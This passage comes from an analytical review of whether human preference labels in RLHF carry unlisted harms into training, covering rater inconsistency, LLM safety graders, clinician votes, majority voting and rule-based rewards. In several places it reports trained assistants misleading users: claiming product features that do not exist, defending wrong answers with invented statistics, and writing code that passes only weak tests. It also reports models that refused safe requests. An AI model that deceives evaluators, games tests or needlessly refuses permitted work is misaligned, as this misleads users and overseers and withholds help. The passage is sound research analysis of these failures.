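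Random answers and answers based on warmth have different effects when a developer combines the votes. Suppose the imitation would harm this user, and 30 of 100 raters see this and vote for the letter. If the other 70 have no view and choose at random, the letter wins by about 65 votes to 35, and a reward model that matched the votes would score it 0.62 points higher than the imitation. If the 70 instead go by warmth, and 50 of them choose the imitation, the vote is tied and the reward model learns nothing about the harm. Hiring more raters helps with random answers, because they cancel out, but not when most raters respond to the same misleading feature.

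### The same rater, asked twice

When raters disagree, as they often did about Sparrow's open question, they may simply have different values. But differences between raters can't explain why one person would score the same thing differently on two occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale and sometimes saw the same answer twice. For the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score 150 requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). They deliberately included many borderline requests.

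The researchers called two scores inconsistent if the same person had scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. That was true of 36% of the pairs of scores in PluriHarms and 20% in PRISM, although an appendix that counts far more PRISM pairs reports 55%. The PluriHarms rate is hard to interpret because it rests on only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the requests differ in ways that ought to affect the score, such as how graphic a description of animal cruelty the user wants.

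The other three pairs are more informative, because the researchers judged that each made the same request in different words.

| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find security flaws | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
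| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the security question, many raters changed their scores but the average hardly moved, so a developer could handle this by averaging over enough people. For the reactor question, the average fell by 15 points when the wording changed, and adding more raters would not have fixed that. One person gave the first wording 100 and the second 0.

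Ratings were least consistent on the two technical requests, as one would expect if people improvise on subjects they don't know. But nearly everyone scored the Goldman Sachs question close to zero, so its scores had little room to vary. A single researcher also decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have had a reason to treat the reactor requests differently. The first reactor request asks for a way to raise reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", which sounds more reckless than the second.

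In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical answers at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four seemed to come from confusion about the task, and one from a real but unsettled opinion. These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers sorted only cases that were already inconsistent.

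All 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or plain factual answers. Of the four cases that raised questions of value, three were constructed preferences. This suggests that raters facing a new moral question are more likely to form a preference on the spot than to answer without one. However, the researchers sorted the cases partly by subject matter, which accounts for part of the pattern.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

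To see whether inconsistency affects verdicts about harm, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected if the same number of requests were picked at random from all those she scored

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores for requests on one topic, such as privacy, are no more alike than her scores for unrelated requests. Most raters averaged below 1.

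The paper's main claim is that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by about 13 points, but its appendix supports smaller effects. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged about 13 points higher than those of the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

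To reach a verdict on each request, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view of whether its score was above 50. When they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed for 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the headline figure.

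A change in 11% of verdicts would still matter to a developer, but the figure may be unusually high because PluriHarms has many borderline requests, where a few votes can decide the majority. Removing half the raters at random would also change some verdicts.

Holistic labels are a weaker backstop if the people with the least settled views are also the most permissive, because including them as raters makes it less likely that a majority will call a new harm harmful. Developers can't easily screen them out, because age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers tested hardly predicted who would be inconsistent.

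However, raters who look inconsistent by this ratio may be judging carefully. Li and colleagues generated their requests by writing milder and more harmful versions of the same starting points. A rater who separates mild requests about self-harm from dangerous ones will give widely spread scores within that theme. The ratio could therefore make this rater's views look less settled than those of a rater who marks every mention of self-harm as dangerous.

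Ghafouri and colleagues think preference data can still be useful. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract political question. They also think constructed preferences carry partial information. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. They say it is an open question whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

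PluriHarms raters scored the harm of individual requests rather than comparing answers, so their scores aren't preference data. The scores do show which considerations come readily to mind. Li and colleagues found that direct, tangible dangers such as crime and harm to children raised scores, while psychological and social harms tended to go with lower ones. If raters of answers think in the same way, they will be less likely to mark an answer down for a new harm that works slowly on someone's feelings or relationships.

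### Choosing between patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, a choice few people have ever had to make. Each patient had eight listed features, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled.

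The 404 people who completed at least three sessions went against their own usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient and less consistent when different features favoured different patients.

Twenty per cent is higher than it sounds because the measure counts departures from whichever patient a person chose more often. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score only about 34% to 38%, not 50%. People's choices on the harder comparisons were therefore far from random, but still often inconsistent. A rater faces a similar conflict when a harmful answer is also clear, kind and useful.

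Some of these changes may have been improvements, since people can think a problem over between sessions. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary arbitrarily. Choices alone don't show whether a change came from reflection or tiredness.

The participants had one large advantage over preference raters because they had a list of the features that mattered and didn't have to notice them on their own.

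### When the rules run out

When a harmful case falls outside the rules, a rater working from a list of rules can answer that no rule has been broken, which is correct but misses the harm, or she can stretch the closest rule to cover it.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an LLM grader reached opposite verdicts on the same case under two wordings of a safety policy that meant the same thing. An AI agent had found copyrighted material on a public-health website and republished it in a blog post. Under one wording, the grader decided that the agent had done nothing prohibited. Under the other, it called the agent's conduct unsafe and cited a rule against sharing private or confidential information without authorisation. That rule hardly fits, because the material was already on a website.

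A larger test suggests that graders often disagree about what a rule covers. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user wants an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Three LLM graders, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read OpenAI's full Model Spec and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Each pair of graders agreed roughly 70% of the time, and agreement among all three was moderate (Fleiss' kappa 0.42). Much of the disagreement arose because the graders interpreted the same principles differently.

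For about 18% of the requests where the five models' answers differed most, the graders passed all five by majority vote, which is the "no violation" response. Zhang and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the document lacks the detail to separate better answers from worse ones. However, several different answers may sometimes be acceptable.

But graders did not always pass answers that the rules didn't cover. The majority flagged at least one answer for 82% of the same requests, compared with 24% of requests picked at random. The outcome also depended heavily on how many graders had to object. In the group with the most disagreement between models, all five answers were flagged for 9.7% of requests if two graders had to object to each answer, and for 49.4% if one was enough. These requests tested conflicts between principles as well as gaps in the rules, so the figures don't isolate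 how graders judge harms that no rule covers.

Human raters may fill gaps with their own standards. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 conversations between chatbots and users who were trying to provoke them. Each conversation had safety ratings from 123 people and a reference label from experts. The researchers fitted a simple set of rules to each person's ratings and compared it with the set that best fitted the experts' labels.

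Some raters marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts labelled both kinds of reply safe, but the instructions did not settle either point. Oesterling and colleagues think the objection to changing the subject has merit, since failing to object can look like acceptance.

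These raters did not default to "no violation", but they were judging overall safety, which gave them more freedom than someone checking a single rule. Some raters also mistakenly marked conversations unsafe because of what the user had written, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.

When no rule fits a case, rule-based raters can ask for guidance, which is more useful than passing the case or stretching a rule. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) had people label about 50 trial examples, answered their questions and added missing rules before the main work began. Some disagreement remained over borderline cases. A trial of 50 examples will reveal common gaps in the rules, but probably not a rare harm that first appears in the ten-thousandth answer.

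None of these studies gave the same unfamiliar harms to both kinds of rater. A fair comparison would mix harmless answers with harmful ones that specialists had identified and the rules did not cover. Some raters would apply the rules and others would choose between answers, and neither group would know which harms had been included. The Sparrow experiment came close, but it did not use preference labels.

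### Harms that come later

Some harms aren't visible in the answer at all, because they depend on what happens after the user acts on it. A rater can only predict them, and the answer itself may distort her prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the problem as a difference between two values:

foresight value = the benefit expected from what the user believes after the conversation

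hindsight value = the benefit expected from what a separate model of the world predicts will happen

An assistant trained on ratings of predicted outcomes can raise its score by making users too optimistic. It gains nothing from this if the rater instead sees an outcome that its answer couldn't influence, even if that outcome is imperfectly simulated.

The researchers tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see the list of features. They scored each purchase as −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement. If it met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

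A language model played the customer, simulated what happened next and chose the better of two interactions. When it judged straight after the conversation, training made customers more satisfied but their purchases worse, and the assistant learned to claim features that products didn't have. When it judged after seeing whether the product met the requirement, customers became more satisfied and made better purchases.

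Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants trained in these two ways. The participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
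| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, even though one was misleading them. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings when users can't check what they are told, though the study covered only simple purchases with pre-written replies.

A rule would have worked here too, because anyone with the list of features could check whether the assistant had described a product accurately. The researchers also used the simulation to look for a failure they had defined in advance, so the study doesn't show that hindsight would reveal a harm nobody expected. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect, which would include a user's gradual dependence on an assistant.

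Raters judging in hindsight also need to see the outcome for the person harmed. The man who asked for his former colleague's address would probably be even happier with the answer once he had found her, so a simulation would reveal the harm only if it included what happened to her.

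## If a rater notices a harm, does the preference label carry it into training?

A rater who recognises a harm and minds it can still only pick one of two answers. Her choice makes the assistant safer only if the label records the harm and the reward model learns from many such labels what the rejected answers had in common. Researchers need to know what a rater thought of each answer, as well as which one she picked, to check whether the label records the harm.

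### Clinicians who voted and also scored

*Preferred, Not Safer* reports 26,804 blinded choices that clinicians made between answers from 13 language models on an online platform called MOOVE. The clinicians also scored answers on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria. On the scale of −2 to +2, a score of −1 meant that an answer could mislead or left out something important, and −2 meant that it was dangerous or seriously misleading.

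For 5,168 of the choices, about a fifth, the researchers could compare a clinician's vote with the same clinician's scores for both answers.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Both scored the same | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

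When the two answers' harmlessness scores differed, the clinician chose the safer answer 93% of the time (54 out of 58). When their accuracy scores differed, the clinician chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time. The paper stresses that in 46.0% of votes the chosen answer was no more harmless than the rejected one, but nearly all of those votes were ties. A tie isn't a failure of the vote, because the clinician should choose between equally safe answers on some other ground.

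When these clinicians noticed a harm, it usually reached the label, which supports the backstop argument. The scores suit this question because they cover only harms that the clinician noticed.

The 93% may overstate how well preference labels reflect harm, though. Hosking and colleagues found that people's general impression of an answer affects how they mark its specific faults, so clinicians may have scored an answer as more harmless because they liked it. MOOVE also asked its clinicians about harmlessness, which most preference tasks do not, and this may have kept harm in their minds when they voted. The figures also don't show how large the differences in harmlessness were, and overlooking a one-point difference is a smaller mistake than picking a dangerous answer over a safe one.

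### Clear, complete and long

The researchers also tested which properties of the answers best predicted the votes. They fitted one formula using only the scores for accuracy and harmlessness, and another using only what they called surface features: length, and the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness. They compared the two with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted formula ÷ log-likelihood of guessing 50:50)

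A value of 0 means that the formula predicts votes no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that it predicts every vote with certainty. The formula based on safety scores reached 0.551, and the one based on surface features reached 0.588. On average (a geometric mean), they gave the winning answer a probability of about 73% and 75%, respectively. A third formula, based on whether answers refused or referred the patient elsewhere, reached only 0.0002, so these clinicians seem not to have rewarded or punished caution.

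The difference between 73% and 75% is small, and the two sets of scores largely measure the same thing. A formula that used all the scores reached 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate values, because safe answers also tended to be clear and complete. Each set still improved the prediction when added to the other, surface features by 0.180 and safety scores by 0.143, so clinicians apparently cared about both.

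It is also odd to call completeness a surface feature in medicine. An answer about painkillers that never mentions bleeding is dangerous because it is incomplete. Counting completeness as a safety score might have reversed the result.

The balance was similar within most specialties. Surface features made up 54% of the explained preference in internal medicine and 66% in urology. The paper takes this as confirmation that expertise does not protect people from being swayed by fluent answers. But every rater was a clinician, so the paper can't compare them with lay people, who might have done much worse.

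### Popular models and safe models

The paper supports its title mainly by comparing models, and this is its weakest evidence. The model that clinicians preferred most, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing harmlessness score (−1 or −2) in 18.0% of ratings. The paper contrasts it with "a more conservative model" (Gemini 2.5 Flash), which came second by preference and failed in 7.2%. DeepSeek-Chat came third and had the lowest failure rate, at 5.0%.

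The top two models' Bradley–Terry scores were 0.82 and 0.73, so the formula predicts that clinicians would choose the leader over the runner-up only about 52% of the time, even though one model's rate of harmful answers was more than twice the other's. The models did not face the same cases, so this may not mean that clinicians overlooked the difference in harm. Clinicians in each specialty picked models that suited their work, and only some models had to interpret images such as heart tracings, which they did very badly. The researchers warn against reading the table as a direct comparison.

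They also report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. Across the 12 models in their table, the correlation is about −0.06, using either raw values or ranks. The missing thirteenth model cannot explain the gap, because no position for it would take the rank correlation below about −0.26. The negative sign is also puzzling. If the researchers used preference scores, it would mean that popular models failed less often, which contradicts their argument. It would mean the opposite if they used rank numbers, with 1 for the favourite.

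The correlation between a model's popularity and its safety was close to zero (−0.06), but with only 12 models the margin of error runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5, even before allowing for the different cases. The comparison of models is therefore weak evidence, and the clinicians' individual votes are much better evidence.

The results on answer length also call for caution. Winning answers tended to be longer, and clinicians gave failing harmlessness scores to 50% of long answers but 23% of short ones. These figures cannot come from the same ratings as the table of models, where no failure rate exceeds 18.0%. Long answers may also have been more common in long, difficult cases, which themselves had more failures.

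As a remedy, the researchers reversed any vote in which the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then ranked the models again. This deals with contradictions but not with ties, and a tie could mean that the clinician gave both answers +2 or both −2.

### Rewarding the less harmful answer

Suppose the assistant writes two replies to the man who wants to find his former colleague. One explains how to work out her address, and the other explains only how to work out her neighbourhood. A rater who notices the harm picks the second because it is less dangerous. The label is correct, but it still marks a guide to finding the colleague as the preferred reply.

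The reward model learns from this label to score the second reply above the first, but without a zero point it cannot learn that both are unacceptable. If the assistant's later attempts all resemble one of these two replies, training will make the neighbourhood guide more common. Only pairs that include a refusal or another safe reply can teach the reward model to score a safe reply above both.

This happened on a large scale in the data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the part in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful answers. The answer they judged less harmful became the "chosen" one. The auditors read about 4,200 chosen answers, a tenth of the total, and sorted them into three groups:

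- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse.
- 44.5% were harmless because the assistant had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the request or writing nonsense.
- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined or explained what was wrong with the request.

The crowdworkers had done what Anthropic asked. The format simply gave them no way to reject both answers.

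The 43.7% probably includes some trivial cases, because the auditors accepted the crowdworkers' own definitions of a harmful topic, and some of those included farts and alphabet soup. Only one auditor judged each answer, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. But the auditors' complaint about severity is fair, because a preference label gives the same weight to rejecting a rude joke as to rejecting instructions for a violent crime.

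A reward model can still learn a lot from comparisons without a zero point. If raters prefer a neighbourhood guide to an address guide, and other raters prefer a refusal to a neighbourhood guide, the model can rank all three. Problems arise when good answers are scarce, as they were here, or when developers treat the chosen answer as an example to copy. In their own experiments, Chehbouni and colleagues followed a common recipe. They first trained models to imitate the chosen answers and then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts an assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

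They used three small, old models with little safety training, so that any change would come from Anthropic's data. The table shows how often each model refused requests from a public test set after training on the helpfulness data alone and after training on the full data.

| Model | Unsafe requests refused, helpfulness data | Unsafe requests refused, full data | Safe requests refused, helpfulness data | Safe requests refused, full data |
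|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 0.1% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 0.1% | 26.0% |

So training on the labels did teach the models something about harm, even though many of the winning answers were poor. It also taught them to refuse harmless requests and to act confused. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data, and some of those apologies were for not understanding the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the refusals in the table may be expressions of confusion.

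The models also learned to treat mentions of certain groups as a sign that a request was unsafe. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the provocative conversations than in the ordinary ones. After training on all the conversations, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. No rater had voted against mentioning African Americans; GPT-2 learned the association from which words tended to appear together. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 terms for groups like these, GPT-2's refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23%. However, its refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 61% to 49%, and Pythia's refusals of safe requests hardly changed.

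Developers can tell whether a rater chose between two safe answers or two dangerous ones if they also label each answer for safety. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) describes BeaverTails-V, a set of about 30,000 training examples with separate preferences for safety and helpfulness, plus a label that marks an answer as safe or unsafe. PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the datasets used in *CleanRM* (2026), adds 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity to its preferences.

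Absolute labels are noisy too. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that annotators of the original BeaverTails data agreed about 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe. A developer who adds such a label also relies on an overall harm rating, or on a list of categories, to carry into training the harms that the preference label could not.

### When most raters miss it

Developers sometimes collect several votes on the same pair and keep the majority's choice. Majority voting can discard a correct warning from a single rater, as can Sparrow's open question.

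Suppose five raters compare a harmful answer with a harmless one, and the harmful answer is the more attractive. Each rater has a 30% chance of noticing the harm. Those who notice vote for the harmless answer, and the rest vote for the harmful one. The chance that at least three of the five notice is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

If each of five raters independently has a 30% chance of noticing the harm and rejecting the answer, the majority rejects it only 16% of the time. The chance that at least one rater notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. So in about two-thirds of comparisons, at least one rater notices the harm but is outvoted.

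Adding raters makes the majority label less likely to catch a hidden harm. With 25 raters, at least one is almost certain to notice the harm, but the majority rejects the harmful answer less than 2% of the time. A majority vote becomes more reliable with more raters only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, which is often untrue for hidden harms.

Training on every vote separately loses less of the minority's preference for the harmless answer than training on majority verdicts does. In this example, 30% of the votes go to the harmless answer. A reward model that matched those votes would score the harmful answer 0.85 points higher, and one that learned from majority verdicts would score it 1.64 points higher. Either one would still train the assistant to favor the harmful answer. Collecting only one vote per pair does not avoid the problem, because the reward model still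 averages over similar pairs that other raters judged.

Acting on every objection, even from a single rater, would keep the warning but raise more false alarms. If each rater wrongly objects to 5% of harmless answers, at least one of five raters will object to 23% of them, while a majority will object to about 0.1%. Raters would also need a label that lets them object, because a single dissenting vote in a forced choice doesn't show whether the rater saw any danger.

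These figures assume that each rater notices a harm independently of the others. If recognizing a harm takes medical training and none of the five raters has any, the chance that at least one notices it could be close to zero.

### A model that refused everything

A reward model can learn the wrong lesson from a mixture of data even when every label is right. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI found this while preparing a comparison for their work on rule-based rewards. They asked experienced annotators to collect four answers to each safety-related request in a set and score them from 1 to 7 under detailed instructions. They then turned the scores into pairs and added these to a much larger set of helpfulness data.

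The first assistant they trained this way refused every safe request in their test set. It also got a perfect score for safety.

The cause was an imbalance in the examples. For a dangerous request, a polite refusal rightly ranked at the top. For a safe request, a refusal should have ranked near the bottom, but only a third of the safe requests had a bad refusal among their four answers. The data therefore contained three times as many examples of refusals ranked high as of refusals ranked low. The reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, and reinforcement learning then made them more common.

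To fix it, the researchers replaced one of the poorer answers to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50 they had written or collected by hand. A second assistant, trained on the corrected data, did not refuse everything.

The annotators in this episode were following written instructions, so the episode does not count against holistic labels in particular. It does show how much the result depends on contrasts that no single rater can see. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, but it was enough to change the assistant's behaviour completely. This mildly supports the backstop argument, because it suggests that a small number of labels can teach a model to avoid something if they are consistent.

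Labels that catch an unlisted harm rarely have that advantage. They are scattered across many subjects, and other raters' votes contradict them. OpenAI also knew what to look for, so its researchers could count refusals, see that they were unbalanced and write more examples. If nobody has named a harm, researchers can't balance the data for it or test whether the reward model has learned to avoid it.

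### Labels made without asking about harm

Many open models learn from preference data in which safety was not a criterion. One example is UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored its answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and a widely used version reduces those scores to one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) re-scored 500 random pairs to test what the chosen and rejected labels contain.

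Two general-purpose reward models agreed with UltraFeedback's labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A third scorer, trained on the BeaverTails safety data, agreed on only 45.2%, which is slightly but significantly below chance (p = 0.033). By this measure, UltraFeedback's preferences are almost useless for predicting which answer is safer.

However, most random pairs probably concern ordinary requests to which neither answer is dangerous. A safety scorer then has little basis for choosing between them and may just favour the answer that says less. A fairer test would use only pairs in which at least one answer was clearly harmful. UltraFeedback's labels also come from an LLM grader, so the result shows what happens when a grader's criteria leave out safety. Human raters might give safety some weight without being told to.

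*Where do LLM values come from* reports a similar result for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which became safer during the two stages in which it learned from example answers, then less safe during preference training with DPO. The analysis treats more refusals as a sign of safety, so part of the decline may be a drop in needless refusals.

Safety training can survive later preference training that ignores harm. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers first trained three models to act safely and then trained them with DPO to be helpful. At the usual strength, 94% of the gain in safety survived the second stage, and at a higher strength 90% did. A harm that the assistant has already learned to avoid may therefore not return just because later raters overlook it. But the helpfulness labels added no protection of their own, so this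 result is a reason to trust the earlier safety training rather than the labels.

### Training against the rater's blind spots

In the cases so far, raters judged a fixed set of answers. During training the answers change, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of fault, the assistant may produce it more often, and the raters will then miss more faults than before.

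Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, since the students who would later judge it tended to write only a few simple tests. The evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

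RLHF made people approve the outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The researchers also counted how often people accepted the model's mistakes in cases where it was wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Mistakes accepted before RLHF | Mistakes accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
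| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests people thought to write. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's errors misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. A commenter on the critique's LessWrong page reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic. One failed replication does not refute all three results, but the rise of 18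 to 24 points is no longer a reliable estimate of RLHF's normal effect.

Although they are critics, Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in real products. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate feedback is an experimental example.

Wen and colleagues measured errors, not harms, and their models had only 7 billion parameters. If the same thing happens with harmful answers, a residual catch rate measured before training will be too high for the trained assistant. For example, if raters notice an unlisted harm 30% of the time in the old assistant's answers but 20% of the time in the new one's, the chance that a majority of a five-person panel rejects the harmful answer falls from about 16% to about 6%. To check for such a drop, a developer would have to show fresh raters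 harmful answers in the new assistant's style and measure the catch rate again.

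## Do rule-based labels do better, and what does combining the two add?

A developer who doubts that preference labels will teach a model to avoid a harm can write a rule against it and score every new answer by that rule. Mu and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2024, with a method they called rule-based rewards. They added the rule-based score to the score from a reward model trained on raters' preferences, so their work tests one way of combining rules with overall judgement.

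### Rules added to a reward model

The method starts from propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, refuses the request or criticises the user's morals. An LLM grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers used small statements because they had found that language models judge them more accurately than they apply a whole policy. Even so, the largest grader they tried was right about 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%.

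The assistant's reward during training is

R_tot = R_rm + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here R_rm is the reward model's score, each φᵢ is one of the grader's probabilities, and wᵢ is its weight. Some φᵢ combine several propositions into one probability, such as the probability that an answer is an ideal refusal.

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each request. For a dangerous request, these might be a perfect refusal, two clumsy refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. For each pair in which the policy ranks answer a above answer b, they minimised

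max(0, 1 + R_tot(b) − R_tot(a))

This loss reaches zero once a scores at least 1 point higher than b. The target ranking comes from OpenAI's policy rather than human votes. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

Since R_rm is part of the sum, raters' overall judgement could in principle catch what the rules miss. This reward model was poorly suited to that, because its raters had judged only helpfulness and had seen no requests for unsafe content. It scored perfect refusals, clumsy refusals and forbidden content about the same. Yet reinforcement learning on that score alone raised a medium-sized assistant's share of safe answers from about 71% to 85%. These figures assume that two column headings in the paper's appendix are swapped by mistake, as its main text implies. The researchers suspect that raters had rewarded politeness, which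 tends to go with safety.

Rules can also override raters' objections. When a request falls outside the policy's list of unsafe topics, the rules reward complying and penalise refusing. Suppose the system treats the request for the former colleague's address as an ordinary question. The reward model, trained on raters who disliked such guides, scores a refusal 1 point higher than the guide. If the rules add 1.5 points for complying, the guide's total score is half a point higher than the refusal's.

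### Safe answers and needless refusals

OpenAI's researchers compared three assistants by judging their answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

| Training signal | Answers that were safe | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness labels and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness labels and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

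The assistant trained on human safety labels gave no unsafe answers but refused about 15% of safe requests. The one trained with rules refused only 3% but gave a few unsafe answers. Mu and colleagues combined the two measures into an F1 score, which was 97.1 for the rules, 91.7 for the human safety labels and 95.8 for helpfulness labels alone. The assistant with no safety training therefore scored higher than the one that never gave an unsafe answer. The score suits developers who consider a needless refusal as bad as a dangerous answer, but many developers would not weigh them equally.

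The test had only 283 safe requests and 70 that called for a refusal. The safety column also seems to include answers to safe requests, because its standard errors fit a total of about 330 answers. If so, the assistant trained with rules gave about nine unsafe answers and the helpfulness-only one about 21. On 790 unsafe requests from public chat logs, an automated check using OpenAI's own propositions rated 69% of the helpfulness-only assistant's answers safe, compared with 96% for the assistant trained with rules and 99.8% for the one trained with human safety labels. Llama Guard, a separate checking model from Meta, rated 86%, 95% and 99% of their answers safe, respectively.

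Both assistants learned from much the same rules, because the annotators who supplied the safety labels followed detailed guidelines. The comparison therefore did not test rules against overall judgement. For one assistant, people applied the rules and a reward model had to infer them from the resulting comparisons. That inference step had earlier produced an assistant that refused everything.

The test also contained nothing that the rules had missed. It covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and the judges used the same policy that the rules were based on. It therefore doesn't measure how often either kind of label catches harms that the rules miss.

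The researchers also added the rules to the reward model that had learned from human safety labels. The medium-sized assistant then answered 92% of safe requests, up from 75%, while the share of safe answers fell from 99% to 96%. Here the rules corrected the excessive caution of the human labels, which is the reverse of the backstop argument that human judgement will correct the rules.

### Newer comparisons

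Excessive caution is still a problem for preference training. *Suan* (2026) reports that standard methods of training directly on preference pairs often make assistants refuse too much.

A comparison by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggests that rules help mainly with this. In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, they had a large language model rate the answers in about 70,000 preference pairs against ten safety rules, on subjects such as privacy and discrimination. They trained a small reward model to predict the ten ratings and added up the predictions, weighting them either equally or by their own method, ENCORE. They tested the model on the safety part of RewardBench, a public benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

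| Reward model | Questions an assistant should not answer | Safe requests that sound dangerous | All five safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 84.5% | 13.6% | 66.6% |
| Preferences only, with a head start | 80.8% | 60.0% | 82.7% |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 79.4% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| Ten rules, ENCORE weights | 91.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

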